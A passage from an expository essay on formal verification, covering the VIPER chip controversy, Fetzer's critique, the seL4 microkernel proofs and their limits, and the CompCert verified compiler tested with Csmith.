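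The ministry told Parliament in May 1991 that theoreticians disagreed about how far VIPER was "proved" and that nobody had found an error in its design (Hansard, 1991). It added that none of the safety-critical systems under its control used the chip. MacKenzie also knew of no bug in the chips. VIPER may well have been an excellent processor, but most of the evidence its buyers had paid for did not exist.

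### Fetzer's argument

More proof could have filled the gaps that Brock and Hunt found, but in September 1988, while VIPER was on sale, the philosopher James Fetzer published an argument that would have applied even if every link from A to D had been complete. His paper, *Program Verification*, holds that the whole field rests on an ambiguity between algorithms, which are logical structures that people can prove things about, and programs running on a computer, which are physical causes whose effects people can learn only from experience.

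The statement {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 5} can be about an abstract machine or a physical computer. An abstract machine obeys the rule for assignment by definition, so the statement follows from the rule and no experiment could refute it. Fetzer called a proof of this kind an absolute verification. If the statement is a prediction about a physical computer, it needs a further premise, that the computer does what the rule requires when it carries out this instruction. The evidence for that premise is that similar computers have worked correctly so far, but the next run could be an exception. The proof then shows only that the prediction is true if the premise is, and Fetzer called this a relative verification. Because only absolute verification is conclusive and it does not apply to physical systems, Fetzer inferred that a completely reliable way of guaranteeing how programs perform is "not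 even a theoretical possibility".

### Did anyone claim certainty?

In March 1989, ten computer scientists replied with a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), that called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused him of attacking a straw man. He had cited no published claim that verification offers an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware, they wrote, and many technical papers had carefully described its limits. They recommended Cohn's work on VIPER as a current reference.

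Fetzer answered that even if the phrase was missing, the idea was in the writings of Hoare and Dijkstra that he had cited. He also praised Cohn's forthcoming paper, although she was one of three Cambridge researchers who had rejected his analysis in the same issue.

Hoare's writings give Fetzer only weak support. The famous sentence from 1969 claims that pure deduction can reveal all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment". A quotation in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Jon Barwise's September 1989 article about the dispute, omitted those four words. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to point this out. Barwise, a logician, replied that the missing words don't settle the matter, because "environment" could mean the machine's real surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Elsewhere, Hoare's 1969 paper more clearly leaves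 the reliability of the electronics outside the proof. Dudley also noted that Hoare wrote in 1986 that "computers are mathematical machines", but went on to say that all the actual evidence was against this and similar principles.

Fetzer would have done better to cite the VIPER brochure, in which Charter advertised a proof about a chip fifteen months before the ten signatories complained that he had cited no such claim. The signatories were broadly right about the research literature, but brochures are what people read when they buy processors for railway signals.

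### Verification as applied mathematics

Other critics accepted that proofs are about abstractions but argued that little follows from this. Bevier, Smith and Young considered an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. A physical gate does not always behave like the mathematical function, but they thought the difference too small to matter. They argued that anyone who denies that a mathematical model of the gate could be useful must also deny that physical science is possible. McCarthy likewise classed verification as applied mathematics, with the same philosophical problems, "real or fake", as any other branch. He added that we would be far better off if broken machines were the usual reason programs fail. Fetzer's argument concerns the gap between the design and the hardware, but most failures had other causes.

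In 2015 Selmer Bringsjord charged that Fetzer's argument refutes itself, like using a rule of logic to argue that the rule is invalid. People check arguments with brains and computers, which are also physical systems. If physical fallibility defeated every proof about a program, it would also defeat Fetzer's argument. The charge works against anyone who claims certainty for that argument but denies it to everyone else's. It does not refute the more modest point that a prediction about a machine depends on a premise about that machine, which someone has to check by observation.

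Barwise accepted this modest point but rejected Fetzer's pessimism. A theorem about a mathematical model is a good guide to the world when the model fits, though usually nobody can prove that it fits. Engineers accept this when they calculate the strength of a bridge. Computers are easier to model than most things because people built them and know how they work. Barwise thought the real mistake, which he called the Fallacy of Identification, was to forget that a model is different from the thing it models.

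Interpretability researchers can commit this fallacy with a replacement network if they forget that it only imitates the model. They have one advantage over the people who checked VIPER, which is that they have the model's exact weights and can compare the model with its replacement on as many inputs as they like. A theorem about the weights would still assume that the hardware does its arithmetic correctly, as any theorem about a program does.

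Cohn had already concluded that anyone who calls a system verified should name the most detailed description that the proof covers, list the behaviours that the specification leaves out, and state what the proof assumes about normal operation. Each assumption then needs support of some other kind. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, gives the example of security proofs, which typically assume that nobody can break the encryption. Somebody has to deal with that assumption, though not necessarily by formal proof.

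For the step from gates to silicon, VIPER's designers had two companies make the chip by different processes, so that a manufacturing error in one version would be unlikely to appear in the other. In a later NASA-sponsored project on the AAMP5 processor, engineers checked the formal model against the implementation. They found a variety of errors in the formal specification, according to Advanced Technology Center's *vFaat von Neumann Formal Analysis and Annotation Tool* (2003), a set of slides. Publicity has also become more careful. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex*, a press release about a more recent processor, announces a proof that covers all possible executions but warns against relying on any single verification technique.

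Barwise was more worried about what lies outside the machine. Like McCarthy with the airport control tower, he thought that a proof about a whole system needs a model of its surroundings, including what users believe about the program and what they are likely to want from it. He wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. He attributed many of the faults in released programs to designers' failure to anticipate some situation or use. The designers of a language model would have to anticipate anything that anyone might type.

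## The seL4 operating-system kernel

An operating-system kernel also has to handle any input it receives, and in 2009 a team in Sydney finished proving that seL4, a small kernel for ordinary processors, does. The team, from the research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales (UNSW), removed the last "sorry" from its proof on 29 July that year. In the proof assistant Isabelle, a "sorry" marks an unproved step. Supporters still celebrate the date each year, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. The team had proved the functional correctness of a system that does real work, and De Millo and colleagues had thought such a proof impossible.

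### Why the team chose a microkernel

An operating system shares a computer's hardware among programs. Its kernel is the part that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where nothing restricts it, so one fault there can damage everything else on the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that these systems contain thousands of faults (both figures from Heiser (2026), in *seL4*).

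seL4 is a microkernel, which means it contains only the code that has to run in privileged mode. It gives each program its own memory, passes messages between programs, divides processor time among them and sends device interrupts to the programs that handle them. File systems, network software and nearly all device drivers run outside the kernel as ordinary programs, and the kernel stops a faulty one from damaging the others. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" because its users have to build or find everything else themselves.

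Small size matters even more for proof than for security, and it is why the team could prove seL4 correct. Heiser writes that the work of verifying a system grows with the square of the size of its specification. If this is taken literally, a specification a thousand times as long would need a million times the work. Maurer argued in 1979 that splitting a system into separate modules can reduce the work, but the parts of a microkernel depend on each other too much to be split this way.

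### From the specification to the machine code

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels. The scheduler, which decides which program runs next, shows how the levels differ.

The abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel does, but not how the kernel does it. It allows the scheduler to pick any program that is ready to run, or to leave the processor idle.

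The executable specification describes how the kernel does its work. In it, the scheduler keeps lists of waiting programs, searches them from the highest priority down, and lets programs of equal priority take turns. The kernel's programmers wrote this design as a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. They could run the prototype on simulated hardware and try out real programs while their colleagues proved properties of the same design. A mistake in the translation could not undermine the final theorem, because the theorem is about the Isabelle version and the C code, not the Haskell prototype.

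The programmers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C, partly for speed and partly because Haskell programs need supporting software much bigger than the kernel. Here the translation into Isabelle does matter, because if it misrepresented what the C code means, the team would have proved a theorem about a different program.

Two refinement proofs connect the levels, and both work the same way. The team first defined which states of the more detailed kernel match which states of the more abstract one. They then proved that for every step the detailed kernel can take from a matching state, the abstract kernel can take a step that leaves the two matching. For example, if the search through the lists picks a program that is ready to run, the abstract scheduler could have picked it too. Every run is a series of such steps, so the two kernels match throughout.

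The proof allows user programs to do anything between requests and to send malformed or malicious ones. The team did not have to anticipate every attack, because a program can affect the kernel only through a limited set of requests, and the specification gives a result for each of them. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes, gets stuck in an endless loop or follows a null pointer.

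In 2009 one of those assumptions was that the compiler translated the C code correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports how the team removed it. An automatic tool proves that the compiled machine code refines the meaning that Isabelle gives the C code. The work took about two person-years and found small disagreements about what C means, but no genuine compiler faults.

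### Why one pointer is enough

Most of the work went into invariants. seL4 needed more than 150, compared with one for the loop in the program that finds the largest of K numbers, and every operation in the kernel has to preserve all of them. Invariants took 80% of the effort on the step from the abstract to the executable specification.

A good example concerns the reuse of memory. A program can act on an object in seL4 only if it holds a capability, which is a token that identifies the object and lists what the holder may do with it. The kernel records in a tree which capabilities came from which. Before it reuses a block of memory, it must be sure that nothing still refers to anything inside the block. Searching the whole memory would be slow, so the kernel checks a single pointer, to see whether the capability for the block has any descendants in the tree. In simplified form, three invariants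 explain why this is safe:

1. If an object contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
2. Every capability to an object inside the block descends from the block's own capability.
3. If one object refers to another, the other has a way back to it.

Suppose the block's capability has no descendants. Then by invariant 2 there are no capabilities to anything inside the block, and by invariant 1 no object inside it contains references. If something outside the block still referred to an object inside, then by invariant 3 that object would contain a reference back. No object inside contains one, so nothing outside refers to the block's contents and the kernel can reuse the memory.

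Nobody can keep 150 interdependent statements like these in mind while changing a line of C, so the team relied on Isabelle to check whether a change broke any of them.

### Designing a kernel for proof

The team also designed seL4 to be easy to reason about. Interrupts complicate proofs because they can let other code run between almost any two steps. seL4 therefore keeps interrupts off most of the time it is running and checks for waiting ones at a few chosen points. Programs outside the kernel decide who gets how much memory, so the team only had to prove that the kernel carries out those decisions. The programmers also gave up some features of C, such as jumping to an arbitrary labelled line or taking the address of a local variable.

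The kernel was still fast. Klein and colleagues measured 224 processor cycles to send a message, against 206 for hand-tuned assembly code in a comparable kernel on the same board. The proof did not cover this fast route in 2009, and extending the proof to cover it later took five person-months. By contrast, a UCLA project in the 1970s had made its kernel about ten times slower in order to verify it.

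Hoare's warning that reliability requires simplicity still applies, but what seL4's users give up is mainly convenience. The carmaker NIO has sold cars that run seL4 since 2024, yet Heiser admits that most successful deployments involved either the kernel's creators or several graduates of their university. Interpretability researchers can't redesign whatever is hard to understand, as the verifiers could, and have to study the network that training produced.

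### What the proof cost

In 2009 seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page by the research group behind the kernel, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C and the proof at 200,000 lines, enough to fill about 3,500 printed pages. It gives the total effort as about 25 person-years. The itemised account from 2014 comes to slightly less:

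| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Writing the formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Building proof tools and libraries that other projects can reuse | 9 |
| Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proving that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The proofs specific to seL4 therefore took 11 person-years, five times as long as writing the kernel. Klein and colleagues, who had just spent years becoming experts, forecast that a team with the same tools could write and verify a similar kernel in 8 person-years. That is about twice what a standard formula predicts for writing one without a proof.

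The seL4 project cost about $362 per line of code. The industry's rule of thumb for a demanding security certificate, which requires less evidence than seL4 has, was $1,000 per line. The 2009 paper gave that figure as $10,000, which Klein and colleagues later called "an embarrassing typo". Proof was therefore cheaper for software that would need such a certificate anyway, but hardly any software needs one.

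### The bugs

The team found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and student projects before the C proof began in earnest and 144 during the proof. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places that somebody had forgotten to update. In one case, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of the kernel checked for zero. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

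The C code had no deep errors because the team had already found those in the design. The proof linking the two specifications led to about 300 changes to the abstract one and 200 to the executable one. About half fixed mistakes in the algorithms or design, such as a missing check on a user's input, and the rest made the proof easier. So the developers adjusted their specification to suit the program, as De Millo and colleagues had predicted, but attempting the proof also exposed hundreds of real errors.

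The figures of 16 and 144 show that working programs can run on a kernel with well over a hundred undiscovered faults. They do not measure how much better proof is than testing, because nobody had first tried to find as many bugs as possible by testing.

### What changes cost

De Millo and colleagues had argued that real programs change too often for proofs to keep up. The seL4 team has kept its proof up to date since 2009, and the 2014 paper gives examples of the work this required, drawn from experience rather than a controlled study.

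| Change | Time to write | Time to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| A new request that combines several existing ones | 1 day | Less than a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Not reported | About 1 person-year |

The most awkward change was adding reply capabilities, which are single-use tokens that let a program answer a message. The change affected less than 5% of the code. But the kernel creates and deletes these capabilities in the middle of other operations, and many invariants had relied on capabilities being created and deleted only under careful control. Some of the conditions the new proof needed turned out to be false. Repairing the proof took 17% as much effort as the original proof.

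Nobody had to redo the proof from scratch, so the strongest version of the 1979 argument was wrong. Maurer guessed that the change to a proof would not be "that much bigger" than the change to the program. This was right for small changes but too optimistic for reply capabilities. The effort of updating a proof depends mainly on how many invariants a change disturbs, and the number of altered lines is a poor guide to that. Understanding the invariants also sometimes saved work. In one case, it let the programmers replace a patch of about 20 lines with a single line.

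The proof has grown much faster than the kernel. By 2014 the proof had reached 480,000 lines, and Heiser now puts it at well over a million, for a kernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines. Much of the growth comes from proving new theorems and extending the proof to new processors.

### What the theorems cover

To check the specification itself, the team also proved security properties about it. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn information without permission. Availability, also proved, means that one program cannot block another's access to its resources. All three hold only if whoever builds the system hands out the capabilities sensibly.

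Integrity took only about seven person-months. The team proved it for the abstract specification, and refinement showed that it also held for the code. Confidentiality was harder because refinement doesn't always preserve it. Suppose two programs are ready to run and the specification lets the scheduler pick either. A kernel that picks according to a secret bit still refines the specification, since both choices are allowed, but anyone who can see which program runs learns the bit. The team had to remove choices like this from the abstract specification and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. The confidentiality proof took another 20.

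Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody had proved that the abstract specification agrees with seL4's reference manual, which describes in English what programmers can expect from each request. The manual might state, for example, that a program waiting for a signal will find everything else unchanged when it wakes. Proving that requires accounting for every request other programs can make to the kernel in the meantime. By July 2026 Sison's group had nearly finished such proofs for a few requests.

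### Where the faults turned up

The trusted base includes the hardware, the code that starts the kernel, the hand-written assembly code and the management of caches (small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data). It also includes devices that can write to memory without going through the processor.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code. People have found small defects in every class of code that the proof does not cover, including the code that starts the kernel. The Foundation promotes seL4, so it has an interest in reporting a good record, but it also publishes the defects.

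One of these was serious. In July 2026 the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a fault in the kernel for 32-bit Arm processors. A program with enough capabilities could crash the whole system by making the kernel run a cache maintenance operation on memory that was no longer in use. The fault was in every earlier version, including verified ones. The theorem that the kernel never crashes was still true, because it assumes that cache operations work properly, and here they did not. The two standard toolkits for building seL4 systems don't give programs the capabilities needed to trigger the fault. For the next release, 17.0.0, developers reviewed the code that the proofs don't cover, and Anthropic reported a number of the problems they fixed.

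This is a good record for the proof. It also supports Cohn's advice to state what a proof assumes, because the developers knew from the list of assumptions where to look.

### Leaks through timing

Some attacks don't require faulty code. Suppose a program called the Trojan holds a secret and is designed to pass it to another program, the Spy. The kernel gives them no shared memory and no way to exchange messages, but they take turns on the same processor and use the same cache. The Trojan sends a 1 by reading a lot of its own memory, which pushes the Spy's data out of the cache, and sends a 0 by doing nothing. On its next turn, the Spy times its reads of its own data and records a 1 if they are slow or a 0 if they are fast.

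Neither program has accessed anything it was not allowed to access. Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in 2018, uses timing in a similar way to extract secrets from programs not designed to send them. The proof of seL4's confidentiality theorem contains no mistake, but the theorem cannot rule out such leaks because the standard description of a processor's instructions deliberately omits how long they take. The model therefore does not include what the Spy measures.

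Heiser's group has been working on a defence called time protection, which has three parts:

- Partition. The kernel gives the two programs memory that uses different parts of the large caches, so neither can push out the other's data.
- Flush. The small caches and other memories inside each processor core cannot be divided this way, so the kernel empties them whenever it switches programs.
- Pad. Emptying a cache can itself take longer or shorter depending on what the last program did, so the kernel waits until a fixed time, long enough for the worst case, before it starts the next program.

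Experiments led by Qian Ge showed that this works if the hardware supports it, but the x86 and Arm processors tested had no way to flush some of their internal state. Software can try to overwrite the old contents instead. Sison's group found that it could not verify that this worked without knowing exactly how each cache decides what to discard, which manufacturers are unlikely to reveal. The group now has a processor design, developed with ETH Zürich and based on the open RISC-V instruction set, that can flush everything inside the core and wait for a set time.

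The proof that seL4 enforces time protection was still unfinished in September 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). Even when complete, it will assume that the processor flushes and waits as its makers promise. Engineers can test that assumption on a particular chip, but they could not test a general assumption that no attacker would think of measuring time.

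### An attack on a helicopter

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested seL4 in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). One of the vehicles it used was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt the software on its mission computer so that seL4 separated the critical parts from the rest. In 2015 DARPA gave a team of professional attackers six weeks to attack the system, and started them with control of the part that ran the camera. They could disrupt that part but could not break out of it or interfere with the flight.

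Because the attackers began inside the machine, the exercise tested the isolation that the integrity theorem covers. But it did not compare seL4 with an unverified microkernel in the same design, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from the proof and how much from splitting the software into isolated parts. Six weeks without a break-in is also much weaker evidence than a theorem about all possible requests. The exercise is useful mainly as a check on the theorem's assumptions, such as those about the hardware and how the engineers had assigned capabilities. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to steal a drone protected by seL4, and none succeeded.

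### Which versions have proofs

A theorem about seL4 covers one kind of processor with particular settings. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists them, and Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the original verification, has since announced further results. For the standard kernel, the position in late 2026 is:

| Processor | C code meets the specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches the C |
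|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Reported in 2021, but not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without the fast message route | Not listed | Not listed |

Which proofs apply depends on the kernel's settings. If a user of the 32-bit Arm version switches on support for virtual machines, only the functional-correctness proof still applies. A newer version of the kernel can limit how much processor time each program gets, which cars and other machines with urgent tasks need. Proofcraft finished the functional-correctness proof of that version for RISC-V in June 2026, and the proof for 64-bit Arm is under way.

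All of these proofs assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core, although most modern processors have several. seL4 can run on several cores, but without a proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a crash in a multicore version caused by an invalid pointer, an error the proof rules out on a single core. With several cores, two parts of the kernel could change the same data at once, so the current multicore version uses a lock to make them take turns. Researchers at UNSW found that the lock can add around 50% to the time critical operations take. They favour running a separate copy of the kernel on each core, which needs no lock and keeps each copy close to the kernel that has already been verified. Heiser reported in March 2026 that verification of this design was in progress.

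## The CompCert compiler, tested by people trying to break it

In July 2009, when the seL4 proof still assumed that the C compiler was correct, Xavier Leroy of the French research institute INRIA published an overview of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. The first compiler proof appeared in 1967 and covered only the translation of arithmetic expressions, and CompCert's *Context and motivations* dates the first machine-checked one to 1972. Unlike earlier verified compilers, CompCert translated most of C and produced code fast enough for real products. In 2011, a group at the University of Utah published the results of a long attempt to make it fail.

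### A specification that fits in a sentence

A compiler's specification is that the compiled program must behave as the source program does. The people verifying the compiler don't have to work out what users want, because that is the job of whoever writes the source program. One proof of the compiler also covers every program it compiles. If somebody has proved that a program's source code meets its specification, the compiled program meets it too.

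Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, turns this into a theorem. In words:

If the compiler produces a program without reporting an error, and the source program never does anything undefined, then the compiled program does only what the source program could have done.

What a program "does" here means what an outside observer can see, namely whether it finishes and what it reads and writes along the way. Running time does not count. The theorem requires only that the compiled program do something the source "could have done", because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate a function's arguments.

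Leroy points out that the first condition lets a compiler satisfy the theorem by rejecting every program. Only testing can show whether CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

The second condition is that the source code contains no undefined behaviour, meaning actions for which the C standard sets no rules. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018), in *CompCert*, give the example of a program that creates an array with two places, numbered 0 and 1, and then stores a value in place 2. The value may land in unused memory and do no harm. It may overwrite the address the program should return to, and then almost anything can happen. Or the compiler may delete the instruction because nothing ever reads the array. The theorem does not cover such a program, so somebody has to show separately that the source code meets this condition.

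The specification is short only because it relies on long definitions. Proving that two programs behave alike requires first defining what every construct in C and every machine instruction does. Sandrine Blazy, one of CompCert's developers, told ETAPS, a European software conference, that defining a realistic version of C was one of the first challenges. In 2009, the definitions of all the languages made up a tenth of the project's 42,000 lines, and the definition of the source language alone took 1,100 lines. Leroy thought expert review and testing could provide reasonable confidence in definitions of this size.

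### Proving a step once, or checking its result every time

CompCert translates a program in a series of steps, called passes. The 2009 version had 14, with eight intermediate languages between C and the processor's assembly code. The whole series preserves the program's behaviour if each pass does, so the team could prove the passes correct one at a time. Each needed between 1,500 and 3,000 lines. Maurer had hoped for this kind of division, which was not possible with seL4. The whole of CompCert had taken about three person-years by then.

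One way to handle a pass is to prove it correct once, for every program it could ever receive. An optimisation in LLVM, one of the two best-known free C compilers, makes a small example, though it is not part of CompCert. Suppose that a program tests whether

x = a or x < b

where a and b are fixed numbers. If a is less than b, the compiler can shorten the test to x < b. To prove this, take any x. If x equals a, then x is also less than b, so both tests succeed. If x does not equal a, the long test succeeds exactly when x < b, which is the short test.

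In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) found that one version of LLVM got this wrong. When it checked that a was less than b, it treated both as numbers that cannot be negative, which turned −3 into a huge positive number, greater than 0. So it shortened "x = 0 or x < −3" to "x < −3", which gives the wrong answer when x is 0. Anyone trying to prove this version correct would have got stuck at the case where x equals a.

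Leroy proved a whole pass correct by matching steps between two programs, as the seL4 team did, but he started from the steps of the source program, which is generally much easier. This works because, in CompCert's definitions, a program has only one possible behaviour once its inputs are fixed, so a compiled program that can do what the source program does cannot do anything else.

The other way is to leave the pass unproved and check its result every time the compiler runs. CompCert does this when it decides where to keep a program's variables. A processor has only a few very fast storage places, called registers, so variables have to share them. Two variables cannot share a register if the program needs both values at the same time.

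```
a := input
b := a + 1
c := b * 2
return b + c
```

After the second line the program no longer needs a, so b can take over its register. But the last line needs both b and c. For an input of 5, b is 6, c is 12 and the answer should be 18. If b and c shared a register, the 12 would overwrite the 6 and the program would return 24.

Finding a good way to share registers amounts to colouring a graph so that no two neighbours have the same colour. This is a hard problem, and the best methods for solving it are difficult to prove correct. CompCert therefore uses unproved code to find an assignment. A simple checker then confirms that variables which must not share a register are in different places, and that each variable is in the right kind of register. If the check fails, compilation stops with an error, as the theorem permits. Leroy only had to prove that the checker is correct and that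 any assignment it accepts preserves the program's behaviour. A mistake in the unproved code can make the compiler stop or produce slower programs, but it cannot make the compiler produce wrong ones.

This gives people a guarantee about a method's results without anyone having to understand the method, which could just as well be a neural network. Someone still has to define precisely what makes a result acceptable. That definition takes a few lines for register allocation, but nobody knows how to write one for an honest answer to a question.

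### Three years of random programs

Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. Every program ends by printing a single number calculated from the final values of its variables. If one compiler's version prints a different number from the others, that compiler is probably wrong, so the testers do not need to know the right answer in advance.

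The comparison is fair only if each program has exactly one correct meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 more cases in which compilers may choose among several options. Csmith builds a program piece by piece, analyses each new piece and discards it if it could make the program's meaning undefined or dependent on the compiler. It also adds checks that run with the program, for example to keep array positions within bounds.

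Over three years the group reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, at an estimated cost of less than $1,000 per bug. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The commercial compilers did both within a few hours of testing. The group found 79 of the bugs in GCC, the other well-known free compiler, whose developers classed 25 of them as serious enough to block a release.

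CompCert failed too, but in different parts of the compiler. Compilers have a front end that reads the source code, a middle end that does most of the optimising and a back end that produces code for a particular processor.

| Where the bugs were | GCC | LLVM | CompCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | 0 | 10 | 6, all in unproved code |
| Middle end | 49 | 75 | 0 |
| Back end | 17 | 74 | 2, from a gap in the description of the processor |
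| Not classified | 13 | 43 | – |

The figures for GCC and LLVM include crashes. Those for CompCert leave out a handful of crashes, which the theorem does not rule out.

One of the six front-end bugs was another mix-up between signed and unsigned numbers, which made CompCert evaluate −1 as greater than 1. Partly in response, Leroy extended the proof to cover the automatic conversions between number types that had caused the problem.

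The two back-end bugs were errors in the specification. When a function needed a very large block of memory, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432. PowerPC instructions have only 16 bits for that number, so it can't be lower than −32,768. CompCert's description of the processor omitted this limit because its developers expected the assembler, the program that turns assembly code into machine code, to reject such numbers. It did, so no wrong program resulted.

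By early 2011 the group had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert. The version then in development was the only compiler for which Csmith could no longer find any wrong code.

This is strong evidence for the proof, because Csmith was designed to find errors in the middle end, where most of GCC's bugs were. It is also evidence against De Millo and colleagues' claim that there is no good reason to trust a proof that nobody has read. CompCert's simplicity does not explain the result on its own. CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, which leaves fewer opportunities for error, but TCC, which does very little optimisation, was much buggier than either of them. Csmith also found wrong-code bugs in CompCert's unproved code but none in its proved code.

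Csmith's programs contained no text strings, fractional numbers, recursion or function pointers, so the six CPU-years of testing didn't check how CompCert handles those. Testing had also made ordinary compilers much better. In a trial with a million programs, the newest version of LLVM produced wrong code at a rate of only about two in a million. But LLVM's developers had spent years fixing the bugs that Csmith could find, so this rate probably makes LLVM look more reliable than it was.

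Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later returned to CompCert after its developers had added new features. These included inlining, which copies the body of a function into the place that calls it. Leroy had once expected inlining to be very difficult to prove correct. Two runs of a million programs each found no wrong code from CompCert, though the first exposed an error in GCC, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Leroy replied that Csmith had been a great help in finding cases that the developers had forgotten and that made the compiler stop with an internal error.

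### How wrong code can still come out

People have since found more errors in CompCert. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews everything the proof assumes and the faults found there. None of the faults were in the verified parts.

The proof assistant is one possible source of error. Developers have found about one critical bug a year in Coq (now Rocq), the assistant in which Leroy's team wrote CompCert. Such a bug would matter only if the team triggered it by accident, failed to notice, and so proved a faulty optimisation that testing also missed. Monniaux and Boulmé think this very unlikely. Another possible source of error is the tool that converts the verified compiler from Coq into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, so that it can run. CompCert may be the only major project that uses this tool, so it has had little testing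 elsewhere, but Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no case in which it had led to wrong code.

The definition of C has caused some problems. In one program, an outer array with three elements and an inner array with four had the same name. The line that created the inner array also computed the size of the array with that name. Under the C standard the answer is 4, but CompCert gave 3.

Two reasonable definitions can also differ. Gernot Heiser, quoted by Monniaux and Boulmé, explained that compiling seL4 with CompCert would not complete seL4's chain of proofs, because CompCert and the seL4 proof use different logics and nobody could be certain that they make the same assumptions about C. The seL4 team's tool instead checks the output of an ordinary compiler. It applies the same idea as CompCert's register checker, but to a whole compilation.

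Most of the errors were at the end of the process. The verified part of CompCert produces a list of instructions as a data structure. Unproved code then expands the instructions that are shorthand for several real ones and prints the list as text for the assembler. For one rarely used instruction that multiplies and adds, CompCert printed some of the operands in the wrong order. Its routine for copying a block of memory contained a faulty test of whether two registers were the same. The faulty test led to wrong code on four families of processors, with no warning from the compiler, the assembler or the linker, which joins the pieces of a program together.

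Another group of errors did no damage but could have. The specification lists which registers each shorthand instruction overwrites, and on three families of processors the list was incomplete. CompCert happened not to keep anything important in the registers missing from the list. If a programmer had added an optimisation that did, the proof would still have succeeded and the compiler would have produced wrong programs. As with VIPER, nothing kept the specification consistent with what it described.

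These were ordinary programming mistakes, and Monniaux and Boulmé think systematic testing of every case would catch them. They also observe that academics focus heavily on removing the conversion tool and the extra axioms from the trusted base, although neither had caused a known bug. They think the most useful next step would be to test CompCert's description of each processor against the real processor.

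CompCert's developers have gradually extended the proof to more of the compiler. The CompCert website lists a verified parser, which works out the grammatical structure of the source code, in 2014, a verified type checker in 2015, and verified handling of bit fields (numbers packed into part of a memory word) in 2021. Errors still turn up in the parts the proof doesn't cover. The release notes for February 2026, in NewReleases' *AbsInt/CompCert v3.17*, include a fix to how a still-unproved stage of the front end interprets one kind of branching statement.

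### Reactors and aircraft

AbsInt, a German company, has sold CompCert since 2015, mainly to makers of equipment whose failure could kill people. One of the best-documented users is MTU, which builds diesel engines for the emergency generators of nuclear power stations. If the grid fails, these generators power the systems that cool the reactor. In 2017, MTU qualified CompCert for compiling the engines' control software under IEC 60880, the international standard for the most important safety software in nuclear plants.

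MTU had used an ordinary commercial compiler with all optimisations switched off, to reduce the risk of compiler errors. New bugs still appeared occasionally, and engineers had to assess each one and sometimes change their code. With CompCert they felt able to switch optimisation on. Kästner and colleagues report that the worst-case processor load fell by about 28%. An ordinary compiler with optimisations on might have done as well, but MTU had not been willing to trust one.

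The engineers supplemented the proof with other checks. They used a program called Astrée to prove that the source code contained no undefined behaviour, which is the theorem's second condition. They ran a standard set of tests on the stages before the proof begins. For the stages after it ends, they used a tool called Valex, which compares the finished machine code with the instructions CompCert generated and so should catch an instruction printed wrongly. They also tested the finished software in a simulator. Cohn had recommended a similar approach for VIPER, with separate support for each assumption.

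Aviation took longer, although *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, by Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, had evaluated CompCert in 2012 for Airbus flight control software at Level A, the strictest level of the DO-178 rules for aircraft software. Indes, a company that resells CompCert, reports that Airbus is deploying it in Toulouse for undisclosed projects. In early 2026, a new computer for the ATR 42 and 72, two regional turboprops, became the first aircraft computer for which a manufacturer could count the use of a compiler as evidence under the current rules, DO-178C.

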